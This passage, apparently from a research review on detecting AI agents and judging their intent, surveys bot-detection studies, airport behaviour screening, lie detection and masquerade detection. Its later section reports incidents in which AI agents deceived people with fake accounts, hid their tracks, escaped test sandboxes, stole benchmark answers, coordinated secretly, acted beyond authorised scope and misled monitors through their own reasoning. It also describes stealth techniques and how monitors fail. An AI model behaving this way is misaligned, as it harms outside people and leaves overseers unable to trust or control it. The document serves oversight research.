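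How well a detector catches agents also depends on the categories it can choose from. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, 2026) tested detectors that classify every visitor as human or bot. One kind classified 39.1% of agent sessions as human, while another caught them all. After the researchers added a third category for AI agents, none of the three kinds of classifier they tested missed an agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. The signal came from the automation software that passed the agent's actions to the browser, not from how the agent reasoned.

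This is strong evidence against detectors with only two categories, but weaker evidence that agents cannot hide. Every agent session came from Claude operating Chrome through one automation tool, while the human sessions came from a separate dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the tasks or from how the sessions were recorded.

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), published in *IEEE Access*, used two purpose-built websites and found replayed human mouse movement harder to detect than artificially generated movement. The best classifier caught every session with generated movement. It also caught most sessions that replayed movement from a different site, because the movement did not suit the new task. To detect replays of movement recorded on the same site, the researchers had to compare each session with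 earlier ones. They concluded that no single technique is enough.

Some products offer stealth features meant to make an agent harder to detect. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to test sites behind common defences and repeated the visits with stealth features where they were available. These features sometimes made agents easier to detect. With stealth on, the cloud version of Browser Use failed two individual defences that it had passed without it, partly because its traffic now came from IP addresses with a poor reputation. Crawl4AI's stealth mode failed two defences that its ordinary mode passed, but passed one that the ordinary mode failed.

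However, the agents were detected through their network addresses and inconsistent browser properties. Fayolle and colleagues did not analyse mouse movement or typing, so their results do not show that imitating human behaviour backfires. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed all the defences when running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An agent that passes a defence may still be recognisable. Fayolle and colleagues trained their own classifier on network and browser data, and it identified the type of visitor with 99.3% accuracy. But all the human visits came from two of the researchers' computers, so they varied far less than human visits to a public website would.

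In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent remained detectable when they changed only its browser or only its behaviour, but passed every check in their benchmark when they changed both. The timing between actions remained a possible signal for defenders. The near-perfect scores from earlier in the year are therefore best read as results for ordinary products and fairly simple disguises. A determined adversary could be caught less often than those scores suggest.

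### Precursor, a deployed system

Cloudflare now sells this kind of monitoring to websites. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters describe a script that Cloudflare automatically adds to a customer's pages. It records pointer movement, typing rhythm, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's servers check these signals against each other, for example by confirming that typing happens only while a text field is active.

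Precursor gathers this evidence throughout a session and uses it to adjust a score for how likely the visitor is to be automated. Refreshing the page does not reset the record. A website can use Precursor to observe visitors in the background or to require them to pass a check before continuing.

Elmore and Wolters argue that human behaviour is harder to fake consistently over a full session than in a short burst. This is plausible and fits Lugoloobi and colleagues' finding that recognition improves as a session goes on. But Elmore and Wolters give no detection or false positive rates, so a customer cannot tell from their account how many agents the system misses or how many people it inconveniences.

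Precursor records when a visitor presses keys but not which ones, and Cloudflare does not link the signals to user accounts or lasting profiles. These privacy limits sensibly protect the public, but they also prevent Precursor's behavioural signals from exposing misuse that a controller spreads over many sessions.

### From identifying an agent to judging its purpose

A website that could recognise every agent without error would still have to decide which ones had an illegitimate purpose, and these studies provide almost no evidence about that decision. Wang and colleagues describe their work as detection "regardless of intent", and Kang and colleagues gave all six agents the same instructions. The researchers labelled sessions by who or what had produced them, so their classifiers could not learn to distinguish legitimate agents from illegitimate ones.

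There is also reason to expect that this difference is often missing from the data. Suppose the finance agent is a copy of Skyvern that reads ledgers through an accounting website. One controller wants only the weekly cash summary, while another also wants to pass supplier prices to a competitor. Skyvern's source code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and Wang and colleagues measured an average of 9.5 milliseconds. Neither controller chose that gap, and it stays the same whatever they plan to do with the summary.

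The same is true of how the pointer reaches a button, which depends on the automation software, and largely true of the pauses between actions, which depend on the model and the computers that run it. If both controllers give the agent the same instructions and misuse begins only after delivery, even a perfect record of keystrokes and pointer movements cannot help a classifier tell their sessions apart.

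Different instructions can produce different behavioural signals. For example, Claude for Chrome entered text differently when the task specified how to do it. The poor transfer between tasks in both *FP-Agent* and *Known By Their Actions* also suggests that these signals contain information about what an agent is doing. If the dishonest controller's agent had to visit extra pages to collect prices, a classifier might detect this. But an agent preparing for an audit might visit the same pages. The accounting system's log would also be much more direct evidence of which records the agent opened than its typing.

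These signals are no better at detecting the other adversaries. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the same software moves the pointer and types the text as when it follows a legitimate one. When a manager uses a false pretext to ask an agent for salary figures, the website records the agent's keystrokes, not the manager's. In both cases, a monitor would learn more from what data the agent requested and where it sent the results.

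Knowing that a visitor is an agent can still change the probability of harm if agents commit abuse at a higher rate than people. Suppose a site receives 2,000 agent sessions and 8,000 human sessions, and 40 of each are abusive. Learning that a session comes from an agent raises the probability of abuse from 0.8% to 2%. Blocking every agent would stop half of the abuse, but 98% of the blocked sessions would be legitimate. If agents later accounted for half of the legitimate sessions as well as half of the abusive ones, knowing that a session came from an agent would not change the probability of abuse.

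Legitimate use of agents is already common enough to make this a practical problem. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a train ticket for its user, which a website may well want to allow while blocking other bots.

How strongly a disguise suggests bad intent depends on the site's rules. If a site blocks every agent it recognises, both a thief and someone who only wants a train ticket have a reason to use a stealth feature. If the site admits agents that identify themselves, for example by signing their requests, honest controllers have less need to hide, so a disguise is better evidence of bad intent. Even then, some people will hide their software for privacy, or because the product they bought does so by default.

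Behavioural signals are more useful for enforcing rules about who may act, because enforcing these rules doesn't require working out why an agent is there. If an employee has given an agent their password, typing and clicking patterns may reveal that a program is using the account. A bank could reasonably require a person to approve a large transfer, and ask again if it detects signs of automation. A shop may want to exclude agents altogether, which is an issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

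Testing whether these signals can be used to infer purpose would require a different experiment. Researchers could give the same agent software to many controllers and randomly assign some a hidden purpose, while keeping the website and declared task the same. They would then test the classifier on controllers and tasks excluded from its training data. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that mouse, typing and timing signals should not be used to judge intent. If the AUROC were higher, the researchers could repeat the test after telling the controllers which signals the classifier used.

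## Evidence from screening people and computer users

Security agencies tried to judge people's intentions from their behaviour long before anyone monitored AI agents. One of the largest attempts took place at US airports.

### The airport programme

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers, began testing a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) in 2003. By 2012, about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports. They watched queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, which TSA estimated took less than 30 seconds per passenger. Each sign was worth points, and a passenger whose total reached a threshold received a pat-down, a bag search and casual questions. If the total then reached a second threshold, the officers called the police.

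TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007 when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Aviation Security* (2013). GAO examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of lie detection, reanalysed the programme's own validation study, compared the referral rates of 2,199 officers at 49 airports and interviewed 25 officers. It concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural indicators to identify people who might threaten aviation.

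Over two years, officers at the 49 airports picked out about 61,000 passengers. They referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA could not say whether any of the cases it passed on for further investigation was linked to terrorism, because other agencies rarely told it the outcome.

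Officers also applied the indicators inconsistently. Of the 25 interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some behaviours differently. Referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and depended more on the airport than on anything GAO knew about the officer. Differences in the passengers at each airport might explain some of this variation, but TSA lacked the data to show it.

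A 2011 validation study for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, reported much more favourable results. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, meaning one who carried false documents or serious prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. But officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. The points system also favoured SPOT. Officers called the police when a passenger reached a certain total, which was the same for both groups. Passengers picked for their behaviour had already reached the first threshold, while those picked at random started with few points or none, so the first group was more likely to be arrested even if the two groups were equally dangerous.

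The study also reported that 14 of 41 indicators were positively associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO reanalysed all 247,630 referrals, it found 18 positive associations, but also 20 indicators more common among passengers without a high-risk outcome. Neither count is good evidence, because GAO considered the records unreliable and they covered only passengers whom officers had already referred. A referred passenger who lacked one sign had probably shown others, which can make a meaningless sign look like evidence of innocence. The records also leave out dangerous passengers whom officers did not refer, so SPOT's detection rate is unknown.

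DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that the research on lie detection did not reflect conditions at airports, and that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies. GAO replied that some of the research covered high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. DHS's second argument also has a weakness. Fear is only an indirect sign of intent, since passengers who hate flying may look frightened and an attacker may stay calm.

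GAO also cites a 2008 report in which JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, objected that catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants does not show that a method can catch terrorists. The same caution applies to the AgentDojo results because they covered only planted instructions.

In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until the agency reported on its evidence for the behavioural indicators, according to GAO. TSA cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence, and these supported just eight indicators. Most of the rest were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. TSA ended the stand-alone programme in November 2017. Some screeners continued to use behaviour detection, mostly alongside dog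 teams, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) reported that TSA had largely stopped using behaviour detection to refer travellers for extra screening.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

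The judges labelled 47% of lies as lies (their detection rate) and 39% of truths as lies (their false positive rate). A lie was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as a truth to be labelled a lie. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, that label would raise the probability that a statement was a lie from 0.1% to about 0.12%.

Professional experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) analysed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy either.

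*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests two explanations for these results. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give off few reliable signs. Training could fix the first problem but not the second, just as a better monitoring model would still be limited by the evidence it receives. Both explanations have some support. People expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but GAO cites experiments in which liars moved less. GAO also reports that most of the signs researchers have studied, including fidgeting and lack of eye contact, correlate only weakly with deception, which would leave even a well-trained observer with little useful evidence.

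*Why do lie-catchers fail?* also found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A monitor that made the same association would rate a clumsy agent as more deceptive than a polished one.

### Intruders in command histories

Masquerade detection is meant to spot someone using another person's computer account. It is closer to monitoring an AI agent than airport screening is, because it relies on a record of actions rather than on how a person looks.

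Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 UNIX users. They chose 50 users as targets and built a profile of each from the first 5,000 commands. To simulate intruders, they inserted stretches of commands from the other 20 users into the targets' later data. The 40 resulting intrusions made up nearly 5% of the data. The researchers then tested six detection methods on blocks of 100 commands without knowing where the intrusions were.

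| Method | What it treats as suspicious | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the user, especially ones that few people use | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer sequences | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly alongside the user's past ones | 34.2% | 5.0% |
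| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike earlier runs | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | Commands that the method failed to predict | 41.1% | 2.7% |

The first four methods were meant to have a false positive rate of 1%, but none achieved it. With thresholds strict enough to meet this target, even the best methods missed about 70% of the intruders' blocks. False alarms often came in long runs, so several alarms in a row were weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms would be.

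The stand-in intruders were ordinary people doing their own work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, since a real intruder would probably behave more unusually. Because the stand-ins had no hostile purpose, the experiment tested whether a method could notice a change of person, not whether it could recognise hostile intent.

### Measuring what a thief has to do

Ten years later, Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* started from the premise that an intruder who has never seen a computer has to look around, whereas its owner usually knows where things are and searches narrowly.

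Researchers recorded 18 computer science students using their own computers for four days on average. They then randomly assigned 60 other students to three scenarios involving a co-worker's unattended computer. One group had to find information they could use for financial gain, another had to finish an urgent project, and the third could decide whether to use the computer at all. All 60 had 15 minutes with the same set of more than 100,000 files, which none of them had seen before.

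The would-be thieves opened many more files than the other groups and spent more of their time browsing folders. Because the researchers assigned the purposes at random and kept the files the same, this is good evidence that purpose can change behaviour. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on the mouse and typing signals of AI agents.

Ben Salem and Stolfo built a detector that measured, for every two-minute period, files opened, uses of search tools, and the share of actions spent browsing folders. They trained a separate model on each owner's normal behaviour, then tested it on that owner's later activity and on the thieves' sessions. For comparison, they trained models on how often each application ran. They also tried grouping the commands in Schonlau and colleagues' data into categories.

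| Data | What the model measured | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and would-be thieves | Use of each application | 90.2% | 42.1% |
| Students and would-be thieves | Search behaviour | 100% | 1.1% |
| Schonlau and colleagues' data | Individual commands | 98.7% | 66.5% |
| Schonlau and colleagues' data | Categories of command | 94.8% | 60.7% |

The search model probably did better because it measured something the thieves had to do. It also had only three features to learn, compared with 1,169 applications, which helps when there are only four days of data. But simplification alone probably does not explain the improvement. Grouping commands into categories also simplified the older data, where nobody was looking for anything to steal, but hardly improved the results.

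A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the models may partly have learned to tell the computers apart, because the owners used their own computers while all the thieves used one in the laboratory. Testing the detector on the students who borrowed that same computer to finish a project would have helped. If it had flagged them just as often, it would have been detecting unfamiliarity with the files rather than an intention to steal.

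The dataset is also small. It contains simulated intrusions by only 40 people, so a detector that caught all of them could still miss as many as 7% of intruders, at 95% confidence. The false positive rate applies to each two-minute period, so an eight-hour day at a computer would trigger two or three false alarms. For owners who had contributed little data, the rate was between 11% and 15% when the detector caught every intruder.

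The thieves knew that the researchers were recording them and had been urged to hide what they were doing. Many avoided search tools, and some mixed in innocent activity such as reading the news. The detector still caught them, but they did not know which features it used or how the owners normally behaved. Ben Salem and Stolfo explicitly excluded deliberate imitation of the owner from their study, and they suggest adding decoy files for intruders who know the owner's habits. In *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues warn from experience that adversaries can often identify and avoid a detector that works alone.

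### What carries over to AI agents

Human lie detection has a poor record, but monitors of AI agents may not do equally badly. SPOT relied on involuntary signs of fear, and an AI agent has no face or pulse to show them. Its controller may be nervous, but that does not affect the agent's tool calls. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag an agent that does not know its controller's purpose, because the agent would not be lying.

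Agents also leave much better records. For most of the validation study's period, SPOT's database had room for only eight behaviours and six signs of deception per passenger. Schonlau and colleagues left out command details such as file names to protect privacy. A company can log an agent's tool calls in full, including which ledger rows it requested. It can also give the monitor the same log several times to check whether its verdicts are consistent, whereas TSA had no established way to measure whether its officers agreed.

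An agent's normal behaviour is harder to define than a person's. Ben Salem and Stolfo's detector works because owners remember where they keep their files. An honest agent may start each session without that knowledge and have to search as widely as an intruder. Its behaviour also varies by task, since preparing for an audit takes many more ledger queries than writing a cash summary, and a new version of the underlying model may do either task differently. Comparing an agent with others doing the same task therefore makes more sense than comparing it with its own past.

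Several of the methods that Schonlau and colleagues tested updated a user's profile with recent commands that had not raised an alarm. This improved some methods, but it could also let an intruder's commands into the profile, and the uniqueness method was especially sensitive to this. A monitor that learns from an agent's unflagged sessions runs the same risk.

The most useful idea for monitoring agents is to measure actions that a hidden purpose needs and the declared task does not. Narrow searching was a hard signal to fake because an intruder could not easily produce it without knowing the files. For the finance agent, the nearest equivalent is reading invoice lines when account totals would do. Measuring this may work well against an outsider who plants instructions without knowing where the company keeps its secrets. It is less promising against a dishonest controller, who resembles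 an employee stealing through their own account. The controller may already know where the supplier prices are, and so may not need to search for them.

GAO's criticisms of the SPOT study also suggest a better way to test a monitor. A company could mix flagged sessions with a random sample of unflagged ones, then have reviewers examine all of them equally thoroughly without knowing which were flagged. This would show whether flagged sessions contain more misuse and give a rough estimate of how much the monitor misses. But reviewers can miss well-disguised misuse too, so the company should also include test sessions in which it has given the controller a hidden purpose.

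## Cases from deployed systems

A real case comes to light only if somebody notices it, whereas a company that plants a hidden purpose in a test session already knows it is there. The fullest public accounts come from companies and institutes describing events on their own systems. Several of these cases began as cybersecurity tests, but the agents went on to act against real people and organisations.

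### A false story about security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

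The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The story was believable because companies pay people to attack their systems. The group's software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the agents did not see the wider plan. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

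Many of the signals available to a monitor would have been weak evidence of intent. An agent that believes it is testing a client's defences can honestly give that as its reason for each step. The group relied mostly on common open-source security tools, which honest testers use too. Claude kept organised files of the services it found and the passwords it collected, but a genuine security test would produce similar files.

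According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. That rate shows that the work was automated, but a legitimate automated test could be just as fast. The agents also attacked many organisations at once, used stolen passwords to go deeper into their networks, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, which is more revealing than speed. Much of this pattern is visible only across linked sessions, where the theory also predicts that small amounts of evidence add up.

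Anthropic does not give a start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown. The disguise lasted long enough for the group to start the campaign. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them.

The agents' reports were unreliable too. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A monitor that relied on these reports could overestimate some damage and miss other damage. The targets' login records would be better evidence of what the agents had accessed.

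Someone could also have checked the operators' story by asking the supposed client. A real security test has a client who has agreed to it, so this would have tested the story more directly than studying how the agents behaved.

### An agent that invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, asking agents to solve a problem such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

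UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

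These fake accounts are a clear example of an agent producing false signals of legitimacy. The agent aimed them at the people reviewing the code, not at the institute's monitoring, and they failed. But UK AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The institute found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, and the institute had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

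A monitor that judged the agent's purpose might not have done better, because UK AISI concluded that the agent took these actions to complete its assigned task. A monitor like Task Shield, which checks whether each action contributes to the user's task, could therefore have approved the fake accounts. A written profile of the agent's role could have prohibited them, but only if its author had thought to include that rule. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

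### When an agent's answers do not match its actions

After the incident, the institute tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned the model to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary the agent used to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the agent continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

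With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently continued attacks that they said would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

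This is a serious problem for monitors that ask agents to explain themselves, because an agent can correctly describe the harm when questioned and then cause it. If the finance agent correctly answered who may see supplier prices, that would show it knows the rule, but would be weaker evidence that it will follow the rule.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it because it helps models complete tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training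 to confirm this.

The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four.

The low rates are hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models more often recognised that they were being tested for alignment, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, not the harm. It might have behaved differently if the attack had been easier, and a monitor could not detect this from its clean record alone.

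GPT-6 Astra's high rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. However, the attacks went beyond its instructions whether or not the tool results were real.

### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. All the agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

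In one of these tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents that it had studied in depth.

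| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Fable 5's filters against cyber misuse | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The last group failed because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Auto mode's reviewer does not receive the agent's prose, yet it would also have missed one incident, so withholding the prose does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic ran these checks on incidents it already understood, and its monitors may do worse on new ones.

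Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents. That makes the result more worrying, because if an agent's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor by accident, an adversary may not need much skill to mislead one deliberately.

Some evidence also suggested that Mythos 5 adjusted its statements to suit its audience. In follow-up questioning, it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It later acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

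In one of Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result on its own were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the agent had been during the task. This suggests that monitoring might improve if the monitor judged tool results without first reading the agent's interpretation. But a company would need to protect this monitor from instructions planted in the results, for example by having a separate component reduce each result to a few checked facts.

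### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

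Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of a testing environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark they were trying to pass. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

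The behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach, according to the security news site CyberScoop's account of the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

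Hugging Face responded to the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. As the target, Hugging Face had its own records, which did not depend on what OpenAI's agents wrote or on whether OpenAI was watching them.

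OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a system that could recognise the danger but did not use it to stop these agents, and using it was more urgent than improving inference about the agents' purpose. Like Anthropic's checks, OpenAI's judgement came after the company knew what had happened.

An intent monitor could easily have misjudged this case. It would have cleared the agents if it had looked only for malice, and if it had compared their actions with the task, the result would have depended on how the task was described. Stolen answers help an agent get a high score, but they defeat the purpose of a test meant to measure its ability. Either way, Hugging Face had not given the agents permission to enter its systems, so a monitor should have stopped them at their first attempt, without first determining their motive.

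The purpose matters more for deciding how to respond. If a person had set the agents to steal data, OpenAI would need to remove that person's access. Since the agents were trying to pass a test, OpenAI instead needed to change how it trains and contains them. Similarly, a company that found its finance agent using a colleague's password to finish the cash summary would stop the agent immediately, then find out whether the controller had told it to do this before deciding what else to change.

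The agents also coordinated through a secret messaging board, according to Fortune, so a monitor that judged each agent separately could have missed the plan. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could not determine how the behaviour had developed since May.

### Honest agents that set off alarms

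Monitors can also flag ordinary work as an attack. The security company Sophos sells software that watches programs and blocks those that behave like attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes which rules AI coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Some of the rules block an action, and others, called silent rules, only record it.

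Sophos grouped the alerts by tactic, mostly using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It based the shares on the number of machines affected.

| Tactic | Share of blocking alerts | Share of silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access: obtaining stored passwords or keys | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution: running code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion: avoiding security controls | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
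| Command and control: communicating with an outside machine | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Another 4.1% of the blocking alerts came from Sophos's "Disrupt" category. In the cases Sophos examined, agents had tried to run programs that few other customers used, and none of those programs appeared malicious.

Many of the credential alerts came from a rule against decrypting passwords and other private data saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code triggered it through an add-on that lets the agent operate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was correct. A thief would perform the same technical step, and if the agent is compromised, the decrypted data is at risk whatever the user intended.

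Another agent, OpenAI's Codex, tried to install Python by downloading the official installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. After Sophos blocked several attempts, the agent switched to another commonly misused tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to be good evidence of a determined human attacker, but Sophos reports that harmless agents now do this routinely.

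In a third example, the coding agent Cursor tried to make a script run every time the computer started. The script's file name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents.

These figures are not false positive rates, because Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without triggering an alert and did not establish the purpose of every action. A week of data from one company's customers is also a small sample, and Sophos says the change is not yet large. Still, the examples are good evidence that actions once mostly associated with attackers now occur in ordinary work.

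This makes disguise easier because the same action becomes weaker evidence of an attack, as in the earlier example of a company whose honest agents often upload files. It also produces more alerts, and analysts who find that the last hundred came from coding agents doing their jobs may examine the next one less carefully.

A company that reduces this noise by exempting all activity by recognised coding agents will miss attacks that use those agents. Suppose a rule detects 90% of attacks. If 40% of attacks use an exempt agent, the detection rate falls to 54%, and it will fall further as attackers learn about the exemption. The espionage group was using Claude Code itself, so a check that the software was genuine would not have excluded the group from the exemption.

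A narrower, safer exemption would let a known browser add-on open only the session a task needs, while still blocking bulk access to saved passwords. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents but leaving unchanged those that block actions that are risky no matter who performs them.

### When the parties disagree about legitimacy

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while appearing to be an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as that user and does not need to identify itself separately. The case was still before the courts in September 2026.

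Both companies could agree that the agent was buying what the customer had asked for. They disagree about whether the customer's permission is enough or the shop must also consent, and evidence about the agent's purpose cannot settle that. Comet is built on the same open-source software as Chrome, so some technical resemblance between them is normal and does not prove an intention to deceive.

A website has to settle its rules on agents before it can say how accurate its monitor is. Suppose a site receives 1,000 sessions from shopping agents, 10 of them controlled by thieves, and a classifier that recognises browser agents flags all 1,000. Every flag is correct if the site may exclude agents, but only 1% are correct if customers may send agents wherever they can shop themselves.

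### What the known cases leave out

The cases that became public also differ from the ones a monitor would find hardest. Something made each of them visible.

| Case | Who noticed | What exposed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic | Sustained activity | After the campaign was under way |
| Fake accounts | UK AISI | Data leaving through Tor | Up to three days |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | More than two months after the behaviour emerged |
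| Early Opus 4.6 incident | Anthropic | A wider search of old transcripts | About seven months |

A controller who takes one supplier price from an authorised summary would produce none of these signs, so nobody would have a reason to write a report about it. Sustained activity exposed the espionage group, which is evidence that sustained attacks are risky for the attacker, but we can infer little from it about how many short attacks succeed.

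A list of known cases cannot give a detection rate, because it leaves out the cases that were missed. A company that knows of ten disguised sessions would have the same list whether it had missed another ten and caught half, or missed 990 and caught 1%.

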